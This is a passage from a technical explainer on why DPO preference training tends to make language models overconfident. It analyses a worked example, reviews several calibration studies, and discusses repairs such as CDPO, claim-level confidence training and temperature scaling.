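DPO can leave a model underconfident if β is above 1. The hinge loss is lowest when the gap equals its margin, whether the clue is right in 51% of the pairs or 99%, so the resulting probability depends on the trainer's choice of margin rather than the evidence. F-DPO's extra margin has a similar effect. With λ = 100 and β = 0.1, it moves the minimum to a gap of about 103.

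Starting from a calibrated model does not help. If the reference model already gave the fitting city 0.70, DPO at β = 0.1 would add 8.47 to the existing log-probability gap and raise the probability to 0.9999. At β = 1 the probability would still be too high, at 0.84.

These results assume that the model is free to set the gap, that training reaches the minimum, that new pairs resemble the training pairs, and that the model does not memorise individual cellists. If it does memorise them, it can rank every training pair correctly, and both the logistic loss and DPO then keep widening the gaps for as long as training continues. Even the unscaled logistic loss can then produce overconfidence about new cellists. The figures also cover only the split between two answers. If likelihood displacement moves probability to a third city, "Paris" could have 0.9998 of the pair's total and the model could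 still be unlikely to write it.

Early stopping changes the outcome considerably, because the model's probability passes through 0.70 when h is 0.85, a tenth of the way to DPO's minimum. But the held-out DPO loss can't be used to choose that stopping point. It has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.677 by then, and it keeps falling to 0.611, where the probability is 0.9998. A trainer who wants calibrated probabilities has to measure calibration directly on held-out questions.

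No single stopping point suits every kind of question either. Suppose a second group of pairs has a clue that is right 90% of the time. DPO's initial push on this group is twice as strong, so when the first group reaches 0.70, the second is at about 0.84, below the correct 0.90.

### Token probabilities after DPO

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same questions, drawn from seven tests covering reading, common sense, news categories, mathematics and trivia. For multiple-choice tests, they measured confidence as the share of probability on the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the share of probability on "Yes". The table gives averages over the seven tests.

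| Training | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Likelihood loss | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO improved ECE but made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the better ECE to higher accuracy. If a model's confidence is nearly always close to 100%, each extra correct answer brings its accuracy closer to its confidence, even if that confidence is no better a guide to which answers are right.

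That explanation does not fit the trivia questions. On those answered without documents, the model's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.3%, yet its ECE improved from 0.255 to 0.172. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size, and the results for four of these groups suggest why ECE improved. Each cell gives the average confidence, with the accuracy in brackets.

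| Group, from least to most confident | No training | DPO | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.98 (34%) | 0.00 (27%) | 0.31 (23%) |
| 5th | 1.00 (45%) | 0.29 (42%) | 0.46 (44%) |
| 6th | 1.00 (59%) | 1.00 (62%) | 0.64 (64%) |
| 10th | 1.00 (94%) | 1.00 (88%) | 0.94 (98%) |

The model's confidence was close to either zero or one both before and after DPO. DPO moved the jump between these two levels to roughly the point where answers become more likely right than wrong. This lowers expected calibration error (ECE), but it doesn't give the model intermediate levels of confidence, as likelihood training did.

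The result fits the 70% example, because DPO trained the "Yes" and "No" judgements directly, with the wrong judgement as the rejected answer. But the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the result does not show that DPO makes a calibrated model overconfident.

The study's setup also differs from training on false statements. For multiple-choice questions, the rejected answer was a random wrong label. For mathematics and trivia questions, it was an empty string, so training never contrasted a true answer, such as a person's birthplace, with a false one.

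### A small improvement measured from outside

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) found that plain DPO also improved calibration slightly. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 614,000 pairs covering reasoning, factual questions, summaries and dialogue. DPO lowered ECE from 0.112 in the fine-tuned starting models to 0.101, and the Brier score from 0.211 to 0.198.

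About a fifth of these pairs concerned factual questions. The model wrote four candidate answers to each question, and a judge and automated checks, including one against Wikipedia, helped select the pair. Training on these factual pairs is closer to contrastive training on facts than training on empty strings is, but the improvement is an average over all the training data, so it does not isolate their effect.

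Abas and colleagues also took probabilities, where available, from the judge and a separate program that checks claims, rather than using the trained model's own confidence. An outside checker can become better calibrated simply because the new text is easier to check. The paper also gives 0.101 as both the average across tasks and the result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so it is unclear what the figure covers.

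The researchers' default β for their own method was 2. If plain DPO used the same value, the 70% example would imply no overconfidence, so the small improvement would not contradict it. Wrong labels had a larger effect than DPO itself. When the researchers reversed 30% of the preferences at random, plain DPO's ECE on GSM8K rose to 0.162 and its success rate fell from 58.7% to 42.1%.

### Models checking their own answers

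Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, found a clearer loss. They had Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems, then check each answer and write PASS or FAIL. Using DPO with β = 0.1, they trained one version to prefer its own correct solutions to its incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

| Training | Problems solved | Wrong answers marked FAIL | Correct answers marked FAIL |
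|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both versions caught fewer of their own errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes a model more confident generally, including when it is wrong.

The percentages of wrong answers caught are based on small samples. The tests used 350 problems for the first two rows and 250 for the third, which implies that the models caught 40 of 59 errors, 21 of 47 and 19 of 41. The measured drop after training on solutions is 23 points, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40.

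From the same counts, a FAIL verdict was right about 51% of the time before training, 40% after training on solutions and 68% after training on verdicts. The model trained on verdicts gave fewer FAIL verdicts, both right and wrong, but a larger share were right, so it may have become more reluctant to write FAIL without becoming worse at recognising errors. The model trained on solutions did become worse at recognising errors, although the errors it still made may have been harder to spot because it had learned to avoid some of the others.

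These were mathematical solutions, which a model can check by redoing the calculation. The effect on factual answers, such as a person's birthplace, could be larger or smaller because there is no calculation to redo.

### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. On a common-sense test, two models trained on preferences, one of them with DPO, gave mostly high scores. The versions from before that training gave a wider range of scores.

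The researchers traced this partly to the reward models that rate answers during reinforcement learning. They attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the same answer, and reward models consistently favoured the version with the high score, even when human annotators had rejected the answer. A DPO-trained model had the same bias when they used its log-probabilities as the reward.

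Results for Mistral-7B were less consistent. Leng and colleagues compared a DPO version with its starting model on six tests, with and without written reasoning. ECE was worse after DPO in six of the 12 comparisons and better in the other six. The largest improvements, of about 0.04, were on TruthfulQA, where accuracy also rose. The starting model was already badly overconfident on some tests. When it answered GSM8K problems without written reasoning, it was right only 9% of the time, and its ECE was 0.86. The comparison used an existing chat model and tested its factual knowledge, but it doesn't show what training on true and false pairs would have done.

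### Training the stated confidence directly

One repair adds confidence scores to the preference data. Leng and colleagues made two versions of each answer in a preference pair, one with a high score and one with a low score. Their calibrated DPO (CDPO) keeps the ordinary comparison between the two answers and adds two more, which train the model to prefer the high score after the preferred answer and the low score after the rejected one.

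CDPO had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the DPO model it started from in 11 of 12 comparisons. But further training with ordinary DPO on the same dataset's preferred and rejected answers lowered ECE in all 12.

| Test | Before DPO | DPO | More DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, direct answers | 0.331 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.104 |
| Professional knowledge, direct answers | 0.413 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.257 |
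| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.412 | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.189 |
| SciQ (science questions), direct answers | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.097 |

CDPO beat this stronger baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so the confidence scores appear to help. The gains from more DPO are also evidence that DPO doesn't always make stated confidence worse.

For PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, Leng and colleagues tried two other repairs. PPO-M retrains the reward model on the same four versions. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training to

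r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5),

where r is the reward for the answer without its score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore increases the reward of an above-average answer and reduces that of a below-average one. On the common-sense test, PPO-C lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046.

A lower ECE did not always mean that the model had learned to give wrong answers lower confidence. On SciQ, PPO-M brought Mistral-7B's ECE down to 0.011, but its AUC was 0.509, barely above chance. The model was right 89% of the time and had apparently learned to state a confidence near that level for almost every answer.

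These methods also treat every preferred answer as one that deserves high confidence, which is reasonable if annotators prefer true answers. But if they preferred a well-written false answer, CDPO would train the model to state it with more confidence.

### Confidence for each claim

A single confidence score is of little use for a biography that contains both a well-known birthplace and a guessed graduation year. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to split its answer into claims and give each one a confidence score between 0 and 1.

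Training began with the likelihood loss, which taught the model the format, and then used GRPO to keep the claims relevant and checkable. Next, VeriScore checked each claim against web searches, and a larger model rewrote the confidence scores that did not match the results. DPO then used the original and corrected versions as a preference pair. Both versions contained the same claims, so the preference depended only on the confidence scores.

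A final round of GRPO rewarded accuracy. Each supported claim added 0.4 to the reward and each unsupported claim subtracted 0.6, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if the claim was more than 60% likely to be supported. Liu and Wang found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together pushed the model towards high confidence in everything, so the updates in this round skipped the tokens that stated confidence.

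The results on biographies show the effect of each stage.

| Model after each stage | Correct claims | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Likelihood loss | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| GRPO for relevance and format | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| DPO on confidence | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| GRPO for accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

DPO more than halved the ECE here because the pairs rewarded appropriate confidence. But most of that gain reversed the harm to calibration from the two earlier stages, and the final model was still less well calibrated than the original. On FactBench, the collection of prompts from real conversations, however, the final model was better than the original: ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUC rose from 0.541 to 0.667.

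A user can then remove claims below a chosen confidence level. This could explain why accuracy jumped at the DPO stage even though both halves of each pair made the same claims.

### Giving uncertain pairs less weight

Abas and colleagues' TUR-DPO multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight between 0.05 and 1. The weight is lower when repeated analyses of an answer's reasoning disagree or when the claim checker is unsure. TUR-DPO also adds a reward for well-structured reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.087, compared with 0.101 for plain DPO. With 30% of the labels reversed, its ECE was 0.124, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO.

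Weighting alone would not correct the 70% example. Giving all the pairs about little-known cellists half the weight halves both terms of the average loss, so the minimum stays at 8.47. The model takes longer to reach that minimum, so any benefit depends on stopping training early or on other pairs keeping the model from reaching it.

### Cal-DPO calibrates something else

The name of Cal-DPO suggests a repair for overconfidence, but Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, explicitly distinguish their use of "calibration" from the agreement between confidence and correctness. They calibrate the implicit rewards r⁺ and r⁻, the two answers' changes in log-probability since the reference model. The loss is

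−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1/(2β))² + (r⁻ + 1/(2β))².

Cal-DPO's squared terms pull the preferred answer's reward, r⁺, towards a fixed positive value and the rejected answer's reward, r⁻, towards a fixed negative one (5 and −5 at β = 0.1). This counters likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training. During training on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers' rewards fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive with Cal-DPO.

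The loss affects confidence as a by-product. In the 70% example at β = 0.1, the reversed pairs push the gap down, and the loss is lowest when the gap is about 3.7. A model that began at even odds would end at 0.976, if both answers started out unlikely enough for their log-probabilities to move that far. This is less extreme than DPO's 0.9998 but still far from 0.70.

### Repairs after training

Xie and colleagues recommend a last round of likelihood training on the model's own correct answers and on "Yes" or "No" judgements of a mixture of its correct and incorrect answers. This training lowered ECE to 0.034. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with the model's own answers, but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's original solutions.

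The improved confidence was also more useful for deciding when to look up documents. In a test with trivia questions, the model did so only when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had confidence between those values. After likelihood training, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and gained 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 19.8 points when it looked them up for every question. Xie and colleagues did not apply this training to their DPO-trained model, so it is uncertain how much of a contrastive loss's benefit would remain afterward.

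Temperature scaling takes less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the reported confidence. It divides the log-odds of each answer by a number T, chosen to give the best fit on held-out questions with known answers. In the 70% example, T = 10 brings the gap of 8.47 back to 0.847 and the confidence back to 0.70. The same T would correct a group of pairs with a 90% clue, because the minimum of DPO's loss multiplies every group's log-odds by 1/β. Real training rarely reaches that minimum everywhere, so the correction will be less exact.

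Dividing the log-odds by T never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so it can lower ECE but cannot recover the AUC that DPO lost in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. Rescaling also needs precise probabilities. Xie and colleagues read only the 20 most likely tokens and treated the probability of any other token as zero. If "No" is not among the 20, the confidence in "Yes" is exactly 1 and its log-odds are infinite, so no value of T can lower it. Anyone who plans to rescale should save the logits of both "Yes" and "No". The correction should apply only to the reported score, because generating text with T = 10 would make unlikely tokens far too common.
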